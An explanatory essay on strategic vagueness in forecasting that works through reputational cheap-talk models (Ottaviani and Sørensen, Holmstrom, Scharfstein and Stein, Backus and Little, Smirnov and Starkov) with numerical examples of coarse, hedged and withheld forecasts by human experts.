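# Strategic vagueness in forecasting: how concern for reputation shapes warnings, and whether AI catastrophe warnings fit

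## What it means for a forecaster to be vague on purpose

Strategic vagueness means saying less than one knows, or saying it less exactly, because a more exact statement would serve the speaker less well. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, often in managers, share analysts and economic forecasters, whose income depends on how good other people think they are at their jobs. Economists call the desire to seem competent for the sake of future income or influence "career concerns". In several economic models, career concerns lead advisers to pass on less than they know.

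A forecaster may warn that inflation is coming, that a war is a real danger, or that artificial intelligence may end in catastrophe, but leave out a number or a date. The reader then has to decide whether concern for reputation explains the vagueness, and how far to believe the warning. The first answer doesn't settle the second, because a vague warning may still contain most of what the forecaster knows.

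### Four kinds of imprecision

A share analyst who rates a company "buy" may expect its price to rise by 8 per cent or by 80. The rating is clear, and a falling price will prove it wrong. But the analyst would give the same rating for many different private estimates, so readers can infer only the range in which the estimate lies. Economists call this kind of statement a coarse message.

A hedged message is worded so that the speaker can claim several outcomes are consistent with it. A friend who says she "may well" come to dinner can claim she was right whether or not she comes. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, took this to mean odds of about 65 per cent. When he asked the members of the Board of National Estimates, they gave figures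 from 20 to 80 per cent, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin quoted in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018). In a similar exercise in *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015), a proposal for making commentators' predictions testable, a panel read one pundit's loosely worded forecast as anything from 70 to 99 per cent, centring on 85. A group of "Superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, estimated 72 per cent for the same question.

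Even a numerical forecast commits the speaker to little if the range is wide. A builder who promises a new kitchen in "four to forty weeks" is unlikely to be wrong unless the job takes more than forty weeks. But she may have given such a wide range simply because she doesn't know when the tiles will arrive.

The fourth kind of vagueness is leaving out the date. "That tree will come down one day" has no deadline, so no uneventful period can contradict it outright. In November 2010 a group of economists and commentators wrote an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warning that the bank's planned asset purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". The warning has no deadline, and the word "risk" is also a hedge. More than seven years later a blogger complained, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that he knew of no signatory who had apologised. A signatory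 could have answered that a risk can be real without materialising, and that the letter hadn't said when this one would.

These kinds of vagueness can occur separately or together. The 1951 estimate gave a deadline but hedged its probability, and a forecaster could instead give an exact probability with no deadline. Either makes a forecast harder to score, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists imprecise wording among the reasons old forecasts can be difficult or impossible to judge.

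### The forecaster and the evaluator

Economists model the situation as a game to find out when a forecaster gains from any of this. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), everyone starts with the same two priors, one about the event and one about the forecaster's ability. The forecaster then receives a private signal, meaning any evidence that the others lack, such as a conversation with a supplier or the output of her own statistical model. Able forecasters receive more reliable signals. She sends a message to an evaluator, who may be an employer, a client or an electorate. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator compares it with the message and revises his belief that she is able. She cares only about this revised belief, and in the basic version she knows her own ability no better than he does.

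Her message is cheap talk, which means that it costs nothing to send and that nobody can verify it. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of this literature, suggests why verification fails: the signal may be soft information, for which the expert has no proof to offer. Where the payoff is the evaluator's belief about ability, economists speak of reputational cheap talk. (Experts who want a particular decision from their listener belong to a different family of models.)

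Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a forecaster can convey information only if the evaluator later receives some further evidence about the event. Every forecaster wants to look skilled, whatever her signal. If the evaluator never learned what happened, all forecasters would send whichever message looked best, and he could learn nothing from any of them. If he will see the outcome, a forecaster who has seen signs of rain has a reason to prefer the message "rain", because she thinks it more likely to match the weather. This later comparison of forecast and event is called state validation, and an undated warning postpones it, perhaps forever.

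The solution of the game is an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy and the beliefs are correct. Because his beliefs are correct, the evaluator understands the forecaster's incentives and reads her words accordingly. If analysts say "buy" about mediocre shares, he takes "buy" to mean "mediocre or better". *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) describes evaluators in a market who form a conjecture about how forecasters turn signals into forecasts, then use it to infer the signal from the forecast. Vagueness therefore survives in equilibrium because the audience would have no good reason to trust a more exact statement, not because it fools them. In the main model of *Professional Advice*, at most two distinct messages remain, however rich the language.

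### Reputation as a belief

In these models, a forecaster's reputation is the probability the evaluator assigns to the forecaster being able. The evaluator updates it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose that an able forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time and an unable one 50 per cent, no better than a coin, and that at first the two are equally likely. Out of 200 such forecasters 100 are able. On a single yes-or-no question 80 of the able and 50 of the unable will be right. An evaluator who sees a correct call therefore knows that he is looking at one of 130 people, 80 of whom are able:

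P(able | correct) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.615

An error puts the forecaster among 70 people, of whom only 20 are able:

P(able | wrong) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.286

The error lowers the forecaster's reputation by about 0.21, while the correct call raises it by only about 0.12. The error is stronger evidence about ability because able forecasters seldom err. With these numbers, the forecaster needs two further correct calls to regain the original reputation.

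On average, making a forecast leaves a forecaster's reputation unchanged. If she does not know her own ability, she expects to be right 65 per cent of the time, which would raise her reputation from 0.5 to 0.615, and wrong 35 per cent of the time, which would lower it to 0.286. Her expected reputation is therefore 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286, or 0.5, the same as before. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, derived this equality for managers who choose investments. A risk-neutral manager does not mind having his ability tested in this way, but a risk-averse one would rather avoid it, because it is a gamble with no expected gain. If he must invest, he acts much like a forecaster who hedges, preferring projects that could fail for reasons outside his control, since such a failure is weak evidence of his talent.

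### Two early models

Holmstrom wrote his paper in 1982, though it wasn't published in a journal until 1999, to answer the economist Eugene Fama's argument that managers who care about their standing in the labour market will behave well without a special contract. Holmstrom found that this holds only under quite restrictive conditions, and that career concerns can do harm as well as good. In the first half of the paper, a manager can put in unobserved effort to look talented. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so "the manager cannot fool the market", but he has to keep it up because slacking would count against him. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in this half and left its results qualitatively the same.

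The second half ends with an example very close to forecasting. A manager privately knows how promising a project is but cannot prove it. If he proposes only projects above some standard, his employers judge him as if each one were average for that group. A project that barely meets the standard will fail more often than they expect, so he does better not to propose it. But this raises the standard, the same reasoning applies to the projects just above the new one, and in the only equilibrium he proposes nothing. The example shows that being unable to substantiate a claim can suppress good information along with bad. The result depends on the example's particular numbers and pay-offs, though, and I would not read it as a prediction that experts fall silent.

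*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) examines advisers who follow one another. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private signal. With the abilities used above, a signal is right 65 per cent of the time on average. Suppose everyone begins with a 60 per cent belief that the investment will pay. The first manager receives a good signal and invests. The second receives a bad one, which cancels the first and leaves her belief at 60 per cent. If the evaluator assumes that her decision reflects her own signal, following that signal gives her a 40 per cent chance of looking right and an expected reputation of about 0.42. Copying her colleague gives her a 60 per cent chance and about 0.48, so she copies. She would also have invested after a good signal, so an evaluator who understands this learns nothing from her decision. This is a pooling outcome,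 in which able and unable forecasters send the same message, as opposed to a separating outcome, in which their messages differ.

Scharfstein and Stein explained the copying somewhat differently. They assumed that able managers' signals tend to agree, so two managers who fail together may have been able but unlucky, while one who fails alone looks incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this sharing of blame is essential only in a special case, though Scharfstein and Stein had thought it essential in general. The calculation above does not rely on it.

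### Exact wording and information carried

The second manager's decision was definite but gave the evaluator no information. A numerical forecast can be just as uninformative. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town, and a forecaster there announces "30 per cent" every morning. A listener who knows the climate learns nothing from her. She still passes the usual test of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, because over the years it does rain on 30 per cent of the days to which she gave that figure. Marinovic and colleagues note that anyone can pass the test this way.

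Her neighbour never uses a number. He says "looks wet to me" on 80 per cent of the days that turn out rainy and on 10 per cent of the days that stay dry. A listener who knows his habits and starts from a 30 per cent chance of rain can calculate that the chance is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent, when he says it and about 9 per cent when he doesn't. His wording is loose, but it still changes the listener's estimate a lot.

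How informative a message is thus depends on how much more often the listener would hear it if the event were coming than if it were not. The ratio is eight to one for the neighbour's phrase and one to one for the daily "30 per cent". Exact wording helps mainly because the listener has less need to learn the speaker's habits, and some words require little such learning. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published by the CIA, reported general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. The games above leave out this difficulty because their evaluator, unlike the members of the Board in 1951, always knows which signals lie behind which message.

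In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes an officer briefing his superiors on a new airfield. The officer gives its precise position and the length of its longest runway, 10,000 feet. He adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and that the other side could easily enlarge it and possibly will. The judgment that the airfield is almost certainly military contains no figure, but it is surely worth as much to a commander as the length of the runway. Saying that the other side will possibly enlarge the airfield rules out almost nothing.

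If a commentator would have warned of inflation whatever her data showed, her warning is no evidence either way, and a reader should return to the probability he held before he heard it, but go no lower. If she warns only when her signal is strong, her warning deserves weight even without a date, although the reader will have trouble knowing that this is her habit.

A career motive does not amount to bad faith. The models describe what a forecaster gains from each message, given how the evaluator will read it, not whether she intends to mislead. An analyst who says "buy" and expects a rise of 8 per cent has said nothing false. A forecaster with poor evidence may sincerely offer a wide range, and her words will look just like those of a colleague who is protecting her reputation. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the wording of the forecast. Marinovic and colleagues discuss one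 possible source, a comparison of the forecasts that professionals submit under their own names with those they submit to anonymous surveys.

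## Work out what a forecaster judged on accuracy can credibly say

An analyst has to say whether a bank will fail within the year. Everyone starts with the same prior probability of failure, q, and she also has a private signal that points to either failure or survival. She says "fail" or "survive", and at the end of the year an evaluator compares her forecast with what happened. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) begins with a case of this kind, which can be solved by hand because it has only two states and two signals.

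### Two signals

A forecaster's ability, t, lies between 0 and 1, and her signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2. The signal is a coin toss at t = 0 and always right at t = 1. Neither the analyst nor the evaluator knows the analyst's t, but both know its average, Et, so both expect her signal to be right with probability (1 + Et)/2. In the earlier example, the forecasters had abilities of 0.6 and 0, so Et was 0.3 and they were right 65 per cent of the time on average.

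If the evaluator believes that she reports her signal honestly, he will raise her reputation by the same amount for a correct "fail" as for a correct "survive", and lower it by the same amount for either error. She then does best to name whichever outcome she thinks more likely. Honesty can therefore last only if each signal leaves the outcome it points to at least as likely as the alternative. For a signal of failure, Bayes' rule gives

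q × (1 + Et)/2 ≥ (1 − q) × (1 − Et)/2

which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − Et)/2. The same step for a signal of survival gives q ≤ (1 + Et)/2, and the two together are the condition for honest reporting:

(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2

A forecaster can report honestly only if neither outcome has a prior probability higher than the accuracy of her signal. An analyst who is right 65 per cent of the time can report honestly when the prior lies between 35 and 65 per cent. In the earlier investment example, the first manager's decision raised the second manager's prior from 60 to about 74 per cent, which is outside this range.

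Inside the range, honesty is one of three equilibria. Another is pooling, which is also the only equilibrium outside the range. An evaluator who expects uninformative reports will ignore them, so the analyst has no reason to make them informative. In the third, she always reports one signal honestly but sometimes conceals the other. With an Et of 0.3 and a prior of 40 per cent, for example, she always reports a signal of survival but reports a signal of failure only four times in five.

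### A rare event

Banks seldom fail, so suppose the prior probability of failure is 5 per cent. The condition then requires (1 − Et)/2 to be at most 0.05, so Et must be at least 0.9 and the signal must be right at least 95 per cent of the time.

An analyst who is right 90 per cent of the time is not accurate enough to risk predicting a failure. Out of 1,000 such banks, 50 will fail, and she will see a signal of failure for 45 of them. She will also see one for 95 of the 950 banks that survive. So when she sees a signal of failure, the bank fails in 45 cases out of 140, or 32 per cent. She has learned that the risk is more than six times what everybody thinks, but predicting survival is still better for her reputation. At 95 per cent accuracy, she would see 47.5 true signals and 47.5 false ones, and would be just willing to predict failure.

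The evaluator understands all this, so he learns nothing when the less accurate analyst says "survive", and his estimate of the chance of failure stays at 5 per cent. Seeing her signal would have moved his estimate to 32 per cent if it was worrying or to about 0.6 per cent if it was reassuring, a difference that would surely matter to a depositor.

A richer vocabulary doesn't help the analyst when her audience judges the signal it infers from her words. If she could say "32 per cent" instead of choosing between two words, only a signal of failure would give her reason to name that figure. The evaluator would recognise the signal and mark her down if the bank survived, just as if she had said "fail".

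The required accuracy rises quickly as events become rarer. A forecaster needs a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time for an event with a prior of 1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent of the time for one with a prior of 0.1 per cent.

### Why an honest number invites a small lie

When only two signals are possible, an analyst can lie only by claiming the opposite of what she saw. A forecaster who can shade her report slightly is more tempted to do so. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth or inflation, where the prior and signals follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

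Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent next year, but a forecaster's own evidence points to 4. If the two sources are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3. An evaluator who assumes she is honest knows that she averaged the two, so he infers from her forecast of 3 that her evidence pointed to 4. He then judges her by how close that 4 is to actual inflation, because better forecasters have more accurate evidence. But she expects inflation of 3, so the 4 will probably look a point too high. She would rather he thought her evidence had pointed to 3, and for that she must announce 2.5, the average of 2 and 3.

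In general, let μ be the common expectation, s her signal and w the weight that an honest forecaster puts on the signal (one half in the example). Then

honest forecast = μ + w × (s − μ)
most profitable forecast, if he takes her at face value = μ + w² × (s − μ)

Since w is less than one, the second lies closer to what everyone already expected, which is the pull towards the prior. Marinovic and colleagues trace this pull to a conflict of interest over public information. The evaluator wants to remove the common expectation from the forecast to see what the forecaster added, while she wants to use it to make her own evidence look better than it was.

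She can't make a habit of announcing 2.5, because an evaluator who knew the habit would work back from 2.5 to 4, and she would want to shade again. The same problem arises under any rule that gives each signal its own forecast, because she always wants him to think her signal equalled her best estimate of the outcome, and it almost never does. So in equilibrium, some signals must share a forecast.

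Ottaviani and Sørensen prove in *Reputational cheap talk* that the problem extends far beyond the normal distribution. If signals vary continuously and carry some information about ability, honest reporting fails for nearly all priors and nearly all ways of valuing a reputation. Even where honest reporting survives, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in how reputation is valued can end it. Honesty looked easier to sustain in the two-signal case only because a large lie can hurt a forecaster's reputation when a small one would help it.

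They found two special cases in which forecasters still report honestly, though few questions about inflation or bank failures fit either. In the first, the signal is either exactly right or pure noise, as with a clerk who may have glimpsed the number in a sealed envelope or may only have imagined it. If the number could be any point on a continuous scale, only the figure in her head has any chance of being exactly right, so she reports it. In the second, there is no common expectation to shade towards, as when someone predicts where a fair spinning pointer will stop.

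### Direction without strength

How much can she still say? *Professional Advice*, whose published version also dates from 2006, contains the sharpest answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen let the signal s run from −1 to 1, so that its sign gives a direction and its size gives a strength. The state x also lies between −1 and 1. With probability t the signal comes from an informative source and otherwise it is noise, which gives the probability density

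f(s | x, t) = (1 + stx)/2

They call this the multiplicative linear model. In the simplest version, x is 1 if there will be a recession and −1 if there won't, the prior is even, and Et is 0.5. The strongest signal of recession, s = 1, then raises the forecaster's probability from 50 to 75 per cent, while a signal of zero leaves it at 50.

If the evaluator takes her signal to have been m, her reputation changes in proportion to

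mx / (1 + mx × Et)

A forecaster whose signal others take to be the strongest possible (m = 1) gains 0.67 if she is right and loses 2 if she is wrong (the units don't matter). If they take it to be m = 0.5, she gains 0.40 or loses 0.67. Bold claims therefore gain her less when they are right than they lose her when they are wrong. If she has the strongest signal and reports it honestly, her expected gain is 0.75 × 0.67 − 0.25 × 2, or zero. If she pretends her signal is 0.5, her expected gain is 0.75 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.67, or about 0.13. She does best by pretending it is about 0.54. So a forecaster who believes the chance of recession is 75 per cent would like others to think she believes it is 63 per cent.

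Honesty has an expected gain of zero here because honest forecasters, like Holmstrom's managers, can expect no change in reputation on average. *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) uses this fact to explain why, when the prior is balanced, a forecaster's best lie is to claim a signal between a neutral one and her true one. If she claims a weaker signal than she has, recession is more likely than the evaluator would infer from her claim, so she can expect to gain.

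The same reasoning limits the number of messages. Forecasters might try to use three phrases, "no recession", "recession, perhaps" and "recession, surely". A forecaster on the border between the last two has a stronger signal than the average user of "perhaps" and a weaker one than the average user of "surely". She expects to gain by saying "perhaps" and to lose by saying "surely", so she says "perhaps". The border then moves to someone with a stronger signal, who faces the same choice, and it keeps moving until nobody says "surely". Holmstrom's managers stopped proposing projects through a similar process.

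The border between "recession" and "no recession" is stable. With an even prior, a forecaster at the border has a neutral signal, weaker than the average for either group, and she expects to lose the same amount of reputation whichever phrase she uses. Any two messages in use must therefore cover signals on opposite sides of neutral, so there cannot be a third. Ottaviani and Sørensen extend the proof to uneven priors and show that an informative equilibrium in this model never has more than two messages.

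The forecaster's message is therefore coarse in the sense used earlier, because it conveys the direction of her evidence but not its strength. With an Et of 0.5, hearing "recession" moves a listener from 50 to 62.5 per cent, whether the forecaster privately believes 51 or 75. More information is lost when the forecaster is better. At an Et of 0.9, her strongest signal would justify 95 per cent, but hearing "recession" can move the listener only to 72.5.

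Coarse forecasts benefit nobody on average. If forecasters value reputation in proportion to expected ability, their expected reputation is the same in every equilibrium, while their listeners learn less than they could. The strategy paper cites a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a sample of London dustmen had predicted key economic variables surprisingly well. Dustmen have no forecasting careers to protect, but one small sample is weak evidence for the theory.

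### Away from even odds

An expert can credibly convey even the direction only when the prior is close to balanced. In the two-state version with an Et of 0.5, Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate that informative equilibria vanish once the prior passes about 0.507. By symmetry, they also vanish below about 0.493. For priors below one third or above two thirds, no expert is credible, however high her reputation. The table compares these limits with the two-signal condition. For signals of varying strength, the range in the second row comes from solving Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium equation at an Et of 0.9.

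| Expected ability (Et) | Priors that allow honest reports with two signals | Priors that allow any informative message with signals of varying strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% to 75% | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| 0.9 | 5% to 95% | about 43% to 57% |
| Close to 1 | almost any | about 33% to 67% |

The two models give different results for the bank with a 5 per cent prior. A very good analyst can credibly warn of failure in the model with two signals, but nobody can in the model where signals vary in strength. This is because every signal in the first model is equally strong, whereas in the second some forecasters lean only faintly towards failure, and their presence prevents the others from warning credibly.

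Reserving the unpopular message for the most convinced forecasters doesn't keep it in use. As the group that speaks against the prior gets smaller and more convinced, its message becomes a bolder claim, and an error does more damage to a member's reputation. The least convinced member then prefers to join the majority, and the group shrinks again. More generally, when the prior is concentrated enough on either answer, everyone wants to send the message that agrees with it, so that message conveys no information.

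Within the narrow range, equilibrium forecasts can even lean against the prior. With a prior of 50.5 per cent and an Et of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which the forecaster says "recession" only if her signal exceeds 0.329. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of recession at 58 per cent will therefore say "no recession". Listeners aren't misled, because they know that forecasters with her view say this. They put the chance of recession at 42 per cent after hearing "no recession" and at 67 per cent after hearing "recession". The pull towards the prior is a forecaster's incentive to deceive an evaluator who trusts her. It explains why honesty breaks down, but the forecasts actually made may not lean towards the prior.

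The same example shows that a better reputation need not mean a more informative message. A forecaster with an Et of 0.49 has an equilibrium in which her forecast of "recession" moves the listener's belief to 67.072 per cent, slightly above the 67.058 per cent for a forecaster with an Et of 0.5.

Public agreement can also prevent the next forecaster from saying anything informative. Suppose two forecasters with an Et of 0.5 speak in turn, starting from an even prior. If the first says "recession", the common belief rises to 62.5 per cent, far outside the range in which the second can be informative. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, under fairly mild conditions, only a finite number of forecasters in a longer sequence will speak informatively, so learning stops before the audience is sure of the answer.

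### How far the result depends on the model

The limit of two messages is fragile, as the researchers who found it point out. They changed one assumption, so that a forecaster whose signal is pure noise receives extreme signals more often than moderate ones. An extreme claim then looks more like the work of someone who knows nothing, so a middle message becomes attractive. With an even prior and an Et of 0.5, they found an equilibrium with three messages, which divide the signals at about −0.80 and 0.80. The general result is that messages are coarse, and the limit of two depends on the particular model.

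The conclusion about lopsided priors is also weaker when signals are normally distributed. In the inflation example, there is always an equilibrium in which the forecaster says whether her signal is above or below the common expectation, because the two are equally likely. If the prior has a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of one point, and her signal is as reliable as the prior, her two possible forecasts are about 2.6 and 1.4. Each is unbiased on average and looks exact, but she will announce 2.6 whether her honest estimate is 2.1 or 3.

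Listeners still learn little about extremes from that message. In this example, the prior probability that inflation exceeds about 3.65 per cent is 5 per cent. A forecaster whose evidence points to inflation of 5 per cent would privately raise that probability to about 42 per cent. But half of all forecasters announce the higher number, and a message that common can at most double the probability of any event, so her listeners raise it only to just under 10 per cent.

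Two other changes to the set-up matter less than one might expect. If her client takes reports at face value, a forecaster who also cares whether he makes a good decision has the same incentive to shade them. If she cares enough about her reputation, she can still credibly send only two messages, or three when the prior is exactly balanced. Adding rival forecasters makes no difference either, provided that their signals err independently and each forecaster maximises an expected payoff that depends on everyone's true ability. A prize for the single most accurate forecast does make a difference, because it rewards exaggeration. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) instead models an expert whose reputation depends on whether the action taken on her advice was correct.

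The forecaster has reason to be honest again if the evaluator can commit in advance to scoring her by the gap between her forecast and the outcome. If her evidence points to 4 but she expects 3, she should then say 3. But the evaluator would have to ignore what he can infer about her signal, and he has every reason to use it when he next decides whom to hire.

The most important assumption is that the forecaster knows no more about her own ability than the evaluator does. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that this is doubtful for anyone with a long career, because she learns about her ability from past forecasts that she never fully disclosed. Able forecasters have better evidence and so more often reach beliefs far from the prior. A forecaster who knows her ability therefore has a reason to sound more extreme, to show that she is able. When forecasters know their ability, the multiplicative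 linear model has an informative equilibrium for every prior, however lopsided.

In the bank example, suppose half of all analysts know that their signals are right 80 per cent of the time, and the other half know that theirs are no better than coin tosses. In the most informative equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, an able analyst with a signal of failure always says "fail", although she puts the probability at only 17 per cent. Solving for the other group shows that they say "fail" about 22 per cent of the time, as a gamble. From a starting reputation of 0.5, a correct alarm raises an analyst to about 0.78. A false alarm lowers her only to 0.48, because able analysts raise false alarms almost as often as the others do. An analyst who says "survive" about a bank that then fails drops to 0.20. Alarms now carry information, and hearing one raises a listener's estimate of the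 probability of failure from 5 per cent to about 11 per cent.

### Too few alarms

Without that self-knowledge, the pressure on a forecaster who faces a low prior runs towards the expected answer, and the expected answer is that nothing will happen. The analyst who privately put the risk at 32 per cent said "survive". The basic theory thus predicts too few alarms about unlikely events. (Strictly, it predicts too few informative ones, since in a pooling equilibrium the words are arbitrary and every analyst could cry "fail" each morning to an audience that had stopped listening.)

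Later models produce broadly similar results. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds the same pull towards the audience's prior when a judge chooses between two speakers and picks at random if indifferent. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), safe advice reveals nothing about an adviser's ability, so she can protect her reputation by recommending nothing risky, and she fails to recommend some worthwhile risks. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) finds that this kind of caution can increase with reputation when the market learns more about a highly regarded expert from a failure than from a success. Otherwise, caution can decrease with reputation.

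These models do not directly predict vague alarms. Their coarse messages are forecasts like "recession" or "above 2 per cent", which the evaluator can check because he always sees the outcome. The forecaster cannot postpone that check by leaving out the date. Without any check, her message would convey no information, though Ottaviani and Sørensen allow only one possible exception in the multiplicative linear model, when the prior is exactly balanced.

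An expert who publicly warns of a disaster that most people think unlikely has therefore already resisted the pressure in the basic model. She may know she is a good forecaster, care more about the danger than about her reputation, or face an audience that rewards alarming forecasts. If her warning is also vague, the two-message result does not explain why.

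## Ask whether guessing, hedging or silence protects the reputation best

The analysts in those models had to give an answer. Real forecasters can also admit that they don't know, leave out a detail, wait, or say nothing. Concern for reputation may favour any of these or a confident guess, depending on what the evaluator can check later and what he concludes about a forecaster who holds back.

### Admitting ignorance

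A company asks a consultant whether its customers will leave if it raises its prices. She may be unable to say because she is bad at her job, or because the company has never changed its prices and nobody could find the answer in its sales records. Backus and Little (2018) built a model around this difference in *I Don't Know*, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020. A good consultant learns the answer if the question is answerable and otherwise learns that it is unanswerable, while a bad one learns neither. Each consultant knows whether she is good, unlike the forecasters in the basic models so far.

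Suppose that half of all consultants are good, 30 per cent of questions are answerable, and "leave" and "stay" are equally likely. Out of 200 consultants, 30 will know the answer, 70 will know that nobody could know it, and 100 will know nothing.

Under state validation, the company raises its prices and sees what happens. If everyone were honest, 170 consultants would say "I don't know". Only 70 of them are good, so the admission would lower a consultant's reputation from 50 to 41 per cent. If one of the 170 guesses instead, she has an even chance of being right, in which case the client will take her for one of the 30 who knew. If she is wrong, he will realise that she didn't know, and her reputation will fall to 41 per cent. Since a wrong guess hurts her reputation no more than the admission would, she guesses.

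All the others guess too. In equilibrium 115 of the 200 give the right answer, 30 from knowledge and 85 by luck. The client can therefore be only 57.5 per cent sure of what a consultant tells him, even if she is certain. Backus and Little let the client choose a policy on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure his loss as the squared distance between his choice and the best policy. By that measure, guessing removes 85 per cent of the benefit he would have had from honest consultants.

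The client might threaten to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little rule this out by using Markov sequential equilibrium, in which experts with identical payoffs must behave identically and the client must expect them to. A good consultant with an unanswerable question has the same prospects from a guess as a bad consultant, so the client can't tell from a wrong guess which she is. The finding that outcome checks never produce an "I don't know" depends on this restriction. Under more usual definitions of equilibrium, honesty can sometimes be an equilibrium. It would not be one with the numbers above, because an even chance of convincing the client that she is good is worth more to the consultant than a reputation of 41 per cent.

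Suppose instead that the client never sees the outcome, but later asks another economist whether the sales records could have answered the question. This check is called difficulty validation. If the question was unanswerable, a good consultant can say "I don't know", the economist will confirm that nobody could have known, and her reputation will stay at 50 per cent. If she guessed, the economist's answer would reveal it and her reputation would fall to zero.

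A bad consultant can't foresee what the economist will say. If she admits ignorance, there is a 70 per cent chance that the question was unanswerable, which leaves her reputation at 50 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that it was answerable, and her reputation then falls to zero because a good consultant would have known the answer. Her expected reputation is 35 per cent. If she guesses, she passes for a good consultant only when the question was answerable, so her expected reputation is 30 per cent. She therefore admits ignorance too.

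Consultants who know the answer still need a reason to reveal it. If they care only about their reputation and the client will never see the outcome, they gain nothing by naming one answer over the other, so they will tell him only that the question is answerable. They will name the answer if they care even slightly about the quality of his decision, or if he can check the outcome as well as the question's difficulty.

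Let g be the proportion of consultants who are good, a the proportion of questions that are answerable, and q the prior probability of the likelier answer. With a difficulty check and a slight concern for the client's decision, everyone can be honest if

a ≤ g / (1 + g)

and with both checks, everyone can be honest if

a ≤ g / (g + q)

In the example, the two limits are 33 and 50 per cent. The second is higher because a guess must now be right, in addition to the question being answerable. Above these limits, good consultants can still be honest while bad ones guess. With a difficulty check alone, bad consultants admit ignorance four times in five when 40 per cent of questions are answerable, and never when more than two-thirds are.

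| What the client learns later | Consultants care only about reputation | They also care slightly about his decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Advice carries no information | Those who don't know guess |
| The outcome | Those who don't know guess | The same |
| Whether the question was answerable | Good consultants can admit ignorance, but nobody reveals the answer | Good consultants can admit ignorance, and bad ones may too |
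| Both | Good consultants can admit ignorance, and bad ones may too | The same |

A forecaster judged only on outcomes should therefore sound overconfident, which is nearly the opposite of vague. When the event is rare, she sounds sure that it won't happen. With the proportions above, once the likelier answer has a prior of more than 87 per cent, every consultant who doesn't know the answer gives the likelier one. Only consultants who know the answer then raise an alarm, so alarms are always right. But this result assumes that a good consultant has perfect information, and few people who warn of bank failures or wars can claim that.

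Backus and Little conclude that firms with difficult questions may do better if they don't judge experts by results but have them managed by other experts, who can tell whether a question was answerable. They note that technology companies have hired academic economists to run research groups, which fits the theory but doesn't test it, since the companies may have had other reasons. The same idea might explain why academics, whose peers review their work, are often more guarded than consultants.

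### Waiting for a known date

A pundit who covers an election can wait before making a prediction, whereas a consultant with only one meeting must make one then or admit ignorance. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, begin with an example that has two periods, treated here as months. An analyst may make one prediction, in either month, or none, and everyone learns the result at the end of the second month. The analyst knows whether she is an expert, who may discover the result early, or a quack, who never does. Her payoff at the end of each month rises with her reputation at that time, so she cares how she looks both before and after the result is known.

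They look for an equilibrium in which experts announce the result as soon as they discover it and otherwise stay silent. Quacks must then sometimes do each thing an expert might do, which is to predict either result in either month or stay silent throughout. If quacks never did one of these things, the audience would take anyone who did it for an expert, and every quack would want to do it.

Smirnov and Starkov write reputation as odds, so that a reputation of 50 per cent is odds of 1 and one of 67 per cent is odds of 2. Let w be the payoff from given odds, with w = 0 for a known quack. Let E be the odds just after a first-month prediction and S the odds after a silent first month. Let R₁ and R₂ be the odds once a prediction from the first or second month has come true. If the two results are equally likely, a quack is right half the time, and a wrong prediction exposes her because experts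 are never wrong. She is willing to predict in either month only if

w(E) + ½ w(R₁) = w(S) + ½ w(R₂)

An expert who already knows the result will certainly be right. She will speak at once only if

w(E) + w(R₁) ≥ w(S) + w(R₂)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that R₁ must be at least as high as R₂, so the audience must reward a correct early prediction at least as well as a correct late one. The first line then requires E to be no higher than S, so until the result comes in, an analyst who predicts must look no better than one who stays silent. Since reputation can't change on average, silence raises it and prediction lowers it, except in a special case where neither changes it.

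Suppose, for example, that half of all analysts are experts, that an expert who doesn't yet know the result has a one-in-five chance of discovering it each month, and that the payoff is the square of the odds. In the solution, a first-month prediction lowers an analyst's reputation from 50 per cent to 47, while silence raises it to 51. After a silent first month, a prediction in the second month lowers it from 51 to 44, while silence raises it to 53. If an early prediction comes true, her reputation reaches 64 per cent, compared with 61 for a late one. A wrong prediction in either month reduces it to zero.

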